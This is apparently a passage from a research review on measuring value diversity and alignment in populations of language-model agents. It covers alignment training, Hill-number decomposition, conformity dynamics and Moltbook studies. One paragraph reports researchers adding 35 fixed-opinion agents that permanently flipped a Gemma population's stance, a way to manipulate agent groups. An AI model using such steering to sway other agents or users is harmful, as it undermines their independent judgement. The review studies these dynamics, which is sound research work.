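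*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the values that people and language models mentioned when explaining their judgments of moral dilemmas. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both. But the values people mentioned had higher entropy at every level of ambiguity, and the gap grew with ambiguity. Comparing only majority answers would miss most of that difference.

### Whether alignment training narrows diversity

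The claim that alignment training makes AI less diverse could mean that one model becomes worse at playing different people, that it repeats itself more, or that different models become more alike. The third meaning matters most for a population of agents built on several backbone models, but it has the least evidence.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested how well a model plays different people. They trained two versions of each of their six models further on answers from 20 other respondents per country, leaving the United States and Australia out of the data for one version. Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell below 11 in all 12 trained models. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5 for diversity, which means it gave almost the same answers whoever it was playing.

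One trained version of Mistral had an alignment of 69.89 and a diversity of 4.96, which is consistent with the bound. Its misalignment of 30.11 means its diversity could differ from the human reference by up to 60.2 points, and the actual difference was 32.9. Its alignment was only about 8 points higher than that of a program that gave every persona the answers of one randomly chosen respondent. Such a program would score about 62, because people from different countries are 37.9 points apart.

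Part of the collapse may come from the researchers always taking the model's most likely answer. A model that had correctly learned that 60% of similar people choose an option would then give that option every time. That can't explain every case, though. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models always answered "Do not trust very much".

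Before the extra training, the correlation between alignment and diversity across the six models was −0.909, much stronger than the −0.12 that Xu and colleagues found. With only six models, the same method gives a wide interval, from about −0.99 to −0.37. It overlaps with the interval for Xu and colleagues' result from −0.56 to −0.37, so both studies are compatible with a moderate negative correlation. Among the trained models, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

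*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) had each model play many people and compared the spread of its World Values Survey answers with the spread of real people's answers. A score of 1 means the two spreads are equal. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22 before any alignment training, so its answers varied more than people's did. Every model with alignment training scored below 1. In one sequence of training stages, *supervised fine-tuning* (training on example answers) lowered the score by 0.63, and *preference optimisation* (training on comparisons between answers) raised it by 0.05.

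The earlier paper *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used the same kind of simulated population but did not measure values. Small models played up to 1,800 people, who said which colour they associated with a word or which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. In the colour task, each simulated person answered twice, so the researchers could compare variation within a person with variation between people. Models given alignment training on preferences were usually no more diverse than their counterparts without it, and often less diverse. This training lowered diversity by about 0.5 on average, on a scale where real people scored 15.82, so it explains only a small part of the gap in diversity between models and people.

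### Repetition within one model

A model that answers more consistently has lower within-agent diversity, but a population of such models could still have high between-agent diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed one model family, Olmo 3, through its training stages. They sampled 16 answers to each request on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' text embeddings.

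| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

The stage that removed the most diversity differed between versions, which suggests that the training data matter as well as the method. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity, but by another measure its answers still contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency, so even on this task the result is weak evidence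 about values.

Alignment training may also bring out a preference that a model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, taught a base version of Llama to write metaphors, using examples that left out the topics they planned to test. The model still favoured particular images, such as a river for time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich didn't change this. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence on particular images but not introduce it. That seems too strong, because the model did start using the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. The study concerns metaphors from one model at a time.

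*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the cause. It found that ordinary statistical predictors narrowed the range of survey answers even more than language models did. Predictions about individuals tend to fall near the average when they are based on limited information. When the researchers removed the safety training from two models, variance relative to people's rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in one but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in the other.

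### Differences between models

Qiu and colleagues compared two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after matching stages of training. The difference in meaning between their answers, measured by embedding distance, fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimisation and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, but the ways they opened and closed their answers became more different. This is direct evidence that models can become more alike during alignment training, though the study compared only two models and measured general text rather than values.

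Models from different companies can still have different values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies' models differed systematically in how much weight they gave to moral concerns such as loyalty. The study describes its results as preliminary because it used few questions and responses. The results also seem to conflict with the near-identical choices on the Reddit dilemmas, though the two methods may measure different things.

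The derivations suggest that the effect of training on diversity should depend on the target. If every developer trains towards the same average user, diversity must fall as alignment approaches perfection, but better alignment can make models more different when their targets differ. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) tested this by training pairs of initially identical models on feedback from different audiences, one 90% Democratic and the other 90% Republican. The questions and candidate responses were the same for both models in each pair.

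After training on different audiences, two small Qwen models chose different answers to 40.9% of new questions on which the parties disagree strongly, compared with 3.1% after weaker training. Both figures would probably be lower for questions that weren't selected for partisan disagreement. Separate training runs can also produce differences by chance, and training two models on the same audience would show how many arise this way.

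Standard training data may give models little opportunity to learn different values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that preference optimisation usually changes them little, because the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets express similar values. When the researchers made the values in those responses differ more, preference optimisation did change the model's values.

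Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe how the same problem affects users. When a model wrote four responses to a request independently of one another, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. People who would have preferred such a response usually couldn't choose it, so no training method could learn their preference from the data. Asking the model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Increasing the randomness of its word choices had no consistent effect.

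Developers could also change what they train for. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how training towards a single measure of preference can concentrate a model on a few highly rated responses, even when the measure rates many others well. One alternative is to fit a separate measure for each group of users. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) instead trains one model to give each answer with the right probability. Its models had the best-calibrated probabilities in 9 of 15 comparisons, which suggests that further training need not narrow a model's answers. But this method improves the range of one model's answers. If an operator ran a whole population on that model, each agent's answers would vary, but the agents would not differ from one another.

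### When the added value is cruelty

Suppose an operator adds a fifth agent that always favours cruelty to the four single-minded ones. With equal weights, the effective number of positions rises from 4 to 5 at every order. It would rise by the same amount if the fifth agent favoured kindness instead.

Adding a cruel agent can raise a distance-based diversity score even more. Say four agents score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 on a scale from cruel to kind. Their average pairwise distance is 0.17. Adding an agent at 0 raises it to 0.44, more than adding an agent anywhere else on the scale would. Comparing the score with a human reference doesn't solve the problem. The 31 survey topics that Zhang, Xu and Zhang used include immigrants and people of a different race, so some of the disagreement in their human score presumably reflects prejudice.

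One reply is to remove the cruel answers and measure diversity among the rest. Karouzos and colleagues did something similar for tasks with checkable answers, by measuring diversity among all answers and then among correct ones. On a set of short programming tasks, the loss of diversity among correct answers was only 38% of the loss among all answers, so most of what training had removed was variety in mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, the figure was 83%.

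There is no authoritative list of correct values, so someone has to decide which positions are admissible. An operator could exclude every position they disliked and then report that the population covers all the admissible ones. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that the range of possible values is much larger than developers usually recognise, and that even projects that consult the public can lack democratic legitimacy. A fixed list also ignores context. For example, withholding a diagnosis for a day may be defensible when a patient is in shock, but not when the patient has to decide on treatment that afternoon.

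Another reply is to weight diversity by quality, for example by multiplying the effective number of positions by the average quality of the answers. This avoids a sharp line between admissible and inadmissible positions, but it requires a quality score for every position, and raters from the majority may mark down minority views. A population with harmful positions can also outscore one without them if it is varied enough. Ten agents that each hold one distinct position, five harmful with a quality of 0 and five good with a quality of 1, would score 10 × 0.5 = 5, while four agents with four good positions would score only 4.

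Both corrections can fail even in a small population. In the next table, population A has five agents. One favours honesty, one autonomy, one avoiding harm, and two fairness. In population B, a cruel agent replaces one of the fairness agents. Cruelty has a quality of 0 and the other positions have a quality of 1. All scores are at order 2.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected diversity | 3.57 | 5 |
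| Admissible positions only | 3.57 | 4 |
| Diversity × average quality | 3.57 | 4 |
| Share of cruel answers | 0% | 20% |

Population B scores higher than A on all three diversity measures because it has a cruel agent in place of a redundant one. Multiplying the admissible diversity by the share of admissible answers would give B a score of 3.2, below A's. But under the same formula, a population with ten good positions and 50% cruel answers would score 5, higher than both.

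The remaining option is to report diversity and alignment separately. Zhang, Xu and Zhang treat the two as complementary and warn that more diversity is not always better. But two separate scores often don't produce a ranking of populations. If one population is more diverse and another is better aligned, the operator still has to decide whether diversity or alignment matters more.

Average alignment can also hide a dangerous agent. If 999 agents score 90 and one scores 0, the average is 89.91. Reporting the lowest score as well would expose that agent, although it takes many tests per agent to tell a harmful one from one that scored low by chance. If each agent is scored against its own target, an agent told to be cruel can score 100 by obeying.

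Using two kinds of target therefore seems best. All agents would share a target for acts that none of them may commit, and the operator would report the lowest score any agent gets on it. On other questions, agents could have different targets, and the operator would report diversity alongside alignment. By the first derivation, perfect alignment with the shared target would remove diversity only on the questions it covers. The operator would still have to justify the choice of those questions, and the people affected may disagree about that choice as much as about the answers.

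## What happens to diversity when agents interact and decide

A diversity score describes agents at the time they answered. Once agents read one another's messages, their answers may change, which would make the score out of date. Even an up-to-date score may not predict what the agents will decide together.

### Following alpha, beta and gamma over time

Suppose the four single-minded agents, each favouring a different value, talk in rounds, and after every round each agent's shares move halfway towards the group's overall mix. After one round, the agent that always favoured honesty does so 62.5% of the time and favours each of the other three values 12.5% of the time. At order 2, the three parts of diversity change as follows.

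| Round | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.37 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.82 | 1.05 | 4 |
| Eventually | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Gamma stays constant because the other agents together gain exactly as much honesty as the first one loses. A developer who tracked only a pooled index would conclude that the conversation had no effect, even though the agents have become interchangeable. If all four agents had instead come to favour honesty, beta and gamma would have fallen from 4 to 1 while alpha stayed at 1.

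To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs several answers from each agent after every round, because identical agents can look different when each answers only once. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because the researcher can copy an agent along with its memory and question the copies without disturbing the conversation.

### Seeing other agents' answers

Xu and colleagues tested how contact between agents affects the values they express. Five agents, each playing a respondent from a different culture, answered the World Values Survey. They then answered each question again after seeing the other four agents' answers, labelled by culture, and repeated this for five rounds. The researchers ran the experiment on six backbone models from different families. They drew on social identity theory from psychology, which suggests that contact with outsiders can lead people to emphasise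 what sets their own group apart.

All six systems became less diverse, losing 1.27 points on average after the first round. Some then stayed at the new level and many fell further, but none returned to its starting score. Alignment rose slightly in most systems after the first round and showed no trend after that.

The drop is small compared with the gap of about 8 to 24 points between the static systems and the human reference. It is probably not due to chance, since six systems equally likely to rise or fall would all fall only one time in 64. But the agents' values may not have changed. Each agent gave one answer per round, so the distances between agents include random variation. If seeing the others' answers made agents less erratic, their answers would move closer both to one another and to their targets, which is what Xu and colleagues found.

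Agents' answers may also change simply because they answer more than once. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, controlled for this by pairing every group with a solo run of the same agents. In each group, 25 agents with different personas, all running on one small open model, discussed a contested topic for ten rounds. The solo agents started from the same first-round texts but saw only their own earlier writing. A separate model scored each text from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and the variance of these scores measured diversity. The scores measure stances on four topics rather than priorities among values.

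The solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average without any contact. Groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs, so conversation also reduced variance. The 108 runs share 36 solo runs, so they are not 108 independent tests. To see why the control matters, suppose the variance starts at 0.50, the solo agents end at 0.28 and the group ends at 0.10. The group has lost 0.40, but only 0.18 of that is due to interaction.

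The groups ended more extreme than the solo agents instead of settling on a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent that still held a stance was on the same side. Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of prompting agents to resist. In the most successful one, an agent read the arguments in two orders and changed its stance only if both readings moved it the same way. All three preserved some variance, but mostly they delayed its halving by about one round. The gain from the best strategy is somewhat uncertain, because the model that scored the results also helped decide which changes of stance to accept.

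Diversity may also depend on which agents read which others. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes a loss of diversity to the pattern of interaction rather than to how faithfully agents play their personas, though it studied idea generation, not values. Fadel and colleagues found one clear difference between networks, but the networks also differed in how many neighbours each agent had, which may explain it.

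### The same agents can reach opposite conclusions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents choosing between two opinions, such as rehabilitative and punitive justice. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and picked one to support. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of picking the first opinion closely followed

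probability = ½ × (1 + tanh(*c* × (*m* + *h*))).

Here *m* is the fraction of agents holding the first opinion minus the fraction holding the second, *c* is how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

When *c* is 2 and the bias *h* is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 69% of the time, and a large group ends with about 99% of agents holding it. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with the second opinion, the group settles with 94% holding the second, even though every agent is biased toward the first. If *h* were above 0.27 with *c* still at 2, the group would settle mostly on the first opinion from any starting point.

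Groups running on Gemma 3 27B sometimes kept the opinion most agents started with and sometimes abandoned it. From a balanced start, they always came to prefer "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", but when 90% of agents started out favoring "biological sex classification", nearly every group kept it. They chose renewable energy over fossil fuels regardless of the starting split. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a group running on this model could get stuck on the opinion it would not otherwise choose. The figure was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

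An outside group can exploit this. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the ordinary agents switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back after the 35 were gone.

De Marzo and colleagues call such outcomes "collective misalignment", but by this they mean a departure from what the group chooses from a balanced start. That choice may or may not match human values. Their prompt also gave no arguments and only asked agents which opinion to support, so the agents had little to go on except the majority.

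The two outcomes in the worked example have similar diversity scores, even though a different opinion won in each. The order-2 Hill number is 1.02 when 99% of agents hold the first opinion and 1.13 when 94% hold the second. A researcher therefore has to report which opinion won. The researcher also has to start groups from several different mixes of opinions, because one run from a balanced start would show only one of the possible outcomes.

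### Biases that appear only in groups

Tests of single agents can also fail to show which position a group will choose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly paired agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds. With every model tested, the group reached a consensus on one letter. This loss of diversity is unsurprising, because agents earned points for matching and the conventions were arbitrary letters, not values. More interestingly, some letters won much more often than others.

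Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time when they had no history, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They picked it 48.7% of the time in their second round and 56.3% in their third. The bias arose because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Successful matches then reinforced M's lead.

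Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing research in their training data. When asked about the game, most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models treated the game as one against a single partner, so they could not have been reproducing known behaviour of a whole population. Some Llama 3.1 groups also switched from one consensus to another without outside pressure.

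The objection weakens the claim that conventions emerge spontaneously as they do among people. It matters less for measurement, because testing agents one at a time would miss the bias whatever its source. The bias also varies by model. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) tested eleven pairs of words and found that Llama groups almost always converged on the same word in a pair, while GPT groups showed mild effects.

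Running many separate groups of agents could preserve some diversity if the groups settle on different conventions, even though no diversity remains within each group. A strong collective bias removes the diversity between groups too, because it leads most of them to choose the same convention.

### Measurements on Moltbook

Studies of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, examine interaction outside the laboratory, but so far they measure the text of posts rather than values, and they seem to disagree. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook's first weeks and found no convergence. The average post soon settled into a stable pattern, but individual posts remained very different. Agents were as likely to move away from the average as towards it, and commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more similar to it.

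*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed the network for nearly five months and found that agents' posts and comments became less varied. It focused on 30,076 regularly active agents and calculated two scores for each agent every week. The first is the average distance between pairs of the agent's own posts and comments. The second is the average distance from each of those texts to the five most similar texts by other agents. Both scores fell over time, the second only slightly.

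These scores roughly correspond to alpha and beta, although they don't combine into a gamma. A researcher needs both, because an agent can write varied posts that resemble everyone else's or repeat itself in a way no other agent does. The distance to the nearest texts tends to shrink when more agents post, even if no agent changes what it writes, which makes busy weeks hard to compare with quiet ones.

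Both studies may be right, since the first covered only a few weeks and slow narrowing takes longer to detect. Lai and colleagues also found that some agents stayed distinctive. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, those whose agents had more varied output tended to value novelty, supply varied material and step in when the agent became repetitive. So part of the diversity on Moltbook may come from people, and agents left alone might lose diversity faster.

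*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of weights matters. On 9 February 2026, 96% of posts on Moltbook were near-identical commands for trading a digital token. If we count these as one category and weight by posts, the order-2 Hill number for that day can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.96² ≈ 1.09, however varied the remaining posts were. Giving each agent equal weight would show how many agents took part instead of how often they posted.

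Feng and colleagues also compared what agents posted with their stated personas. Average similarity fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 after a week. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their persona after their most popular post than before it. Popularity may not be the cause, since similarity was falling anyway. Li, Li and Zhou also found that agents responded to votes no more than they would to randomly shuffled ones. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't infer the diversity of a population from the personas its operators wrote.

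### Whether diversity predicts decisions

Xu and colleagues tested whether diversity affects decisions using a participatory budgeting exercise, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They ran the sets of five cultures with the lowest and highest diversity scores on Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent chose four of 13 projects, such as green energy or public safety cameras, and did so 20 times, for a total of 400 approvals per system. The low-diversity system's approvals went mostly to a few projects, while the high-diversity system's were spread much more widely. The trend was the same with two other backbone models.

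The researchers acknowledge that the systems also differ in which cultures they contain, so diversity may not be the cause. Agents from one set of countries might like more of the projects. The researchers also built the 13 projects from the 13 topics of the World Values Survey, which they had used to select the two systems. This makes a link between survey answers and votes less surprising than it would be with projects from a real city.

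The agents voted separately, and Xu and colleagues added up the votes. Expected totals depend only on the pooled ballots, so they would be the same if each agent's 20 ballots followed the whole group's mix of votes. The result therefore concerns gamma and can't show whether differences between agents matter. Spreading votes across more projects also doesn't necessarily mean that more projects get funded. If the city funds the four most popular projects, it funds four under either system.

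Huang, Zhao and colleagues had communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents talk freely for 25 rounds, after which each agent proposed two rules for a constitution. Most of the agents got their values from stories about ethical dilemmas. The researchers set diversity through the make-up of each community and did not use a diversity index. Some communities shared one of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, some had a balanced mix and some had no assigned values.

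The researchers sorted the rules by the political philosopher they most resembled. Without assigned values, nearly 90% were Rousseauian, meaning cooperative and based on consensus. With assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% Lockean, meaning concerned with individual rights and fair procedure. The effective number of kinds of rule, at order 2, rose from about 1.2 to 1.5. But this compares agents with and without assigned values, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having different values in one group.

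Huang, Zhao and colleagues also report that balanced communities did best on a combined score for depth of conversation, quality of rules and safety. Larger communities scored higher, with smaller gains beyond 10 agents. In their abstract, they also claim that diversity makes agents' values more stable and that extreme diversity causes instability. They give no figures for either claim in the results, although the agents took a short values survey every five rounds. The only limit they describe there is that adding diversity or agents brings diminishing benefits.

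Which values are common may matter more than how many there are. *Human Values Matter* (2026) varied how many agents in a simulated community held a given Schwartz value. Communities became more stable when more agents held benevolence and less stable when more held tradition. Two populations with identical Hill numbers could therefore have opposite outcomes.

When agents represent people, diversity can also fall before any discussion starts. On *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where agents deliberate for their users, opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview with the user about the topic. Giving agents longer profiles of their users did not make their opinions more distinctive. These figures measure only how similar the texts are, but they are a reason to compare a group's decision with the users' own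 views as well as with the agents' first answers.

A proper test of whether differences between agents matter would fix the backbone model, the number of agents, the questions, the voting rule and the pooled shares. The populations of varied, paired and single-minded agents have the same pooled shares, since each has a gamma of 4. Suppose each of the four agents in a population votes once, and a value can guide policy only if at least two agents vote for it.

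| Population | Beta | Chance that some value gets two votes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied agents | 1 | 91% |
| Paired agents | 2 | 75% |
| Single-minded agents | 4 | 0% |

In this example, gamma does not predict how often the group reaches a decision, but deadlock is more common when beta is higher. A researcher could build the three populations by telling each agent which value to prioritise, drawing the varied agents' priorities at random before every vote. The same design works for cultures. In one version each agent keeps its culture, and in the other the agents draw theirs at random from the same five each time.

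The researcher could then let the agents talk before voting, run each population's agents alone as a control, and check whether the predicted differences remain. Repeating the test with other sets of values would show whether beta still predicts deadlock. The researcher should also choose the index and the outcome measure in advance.
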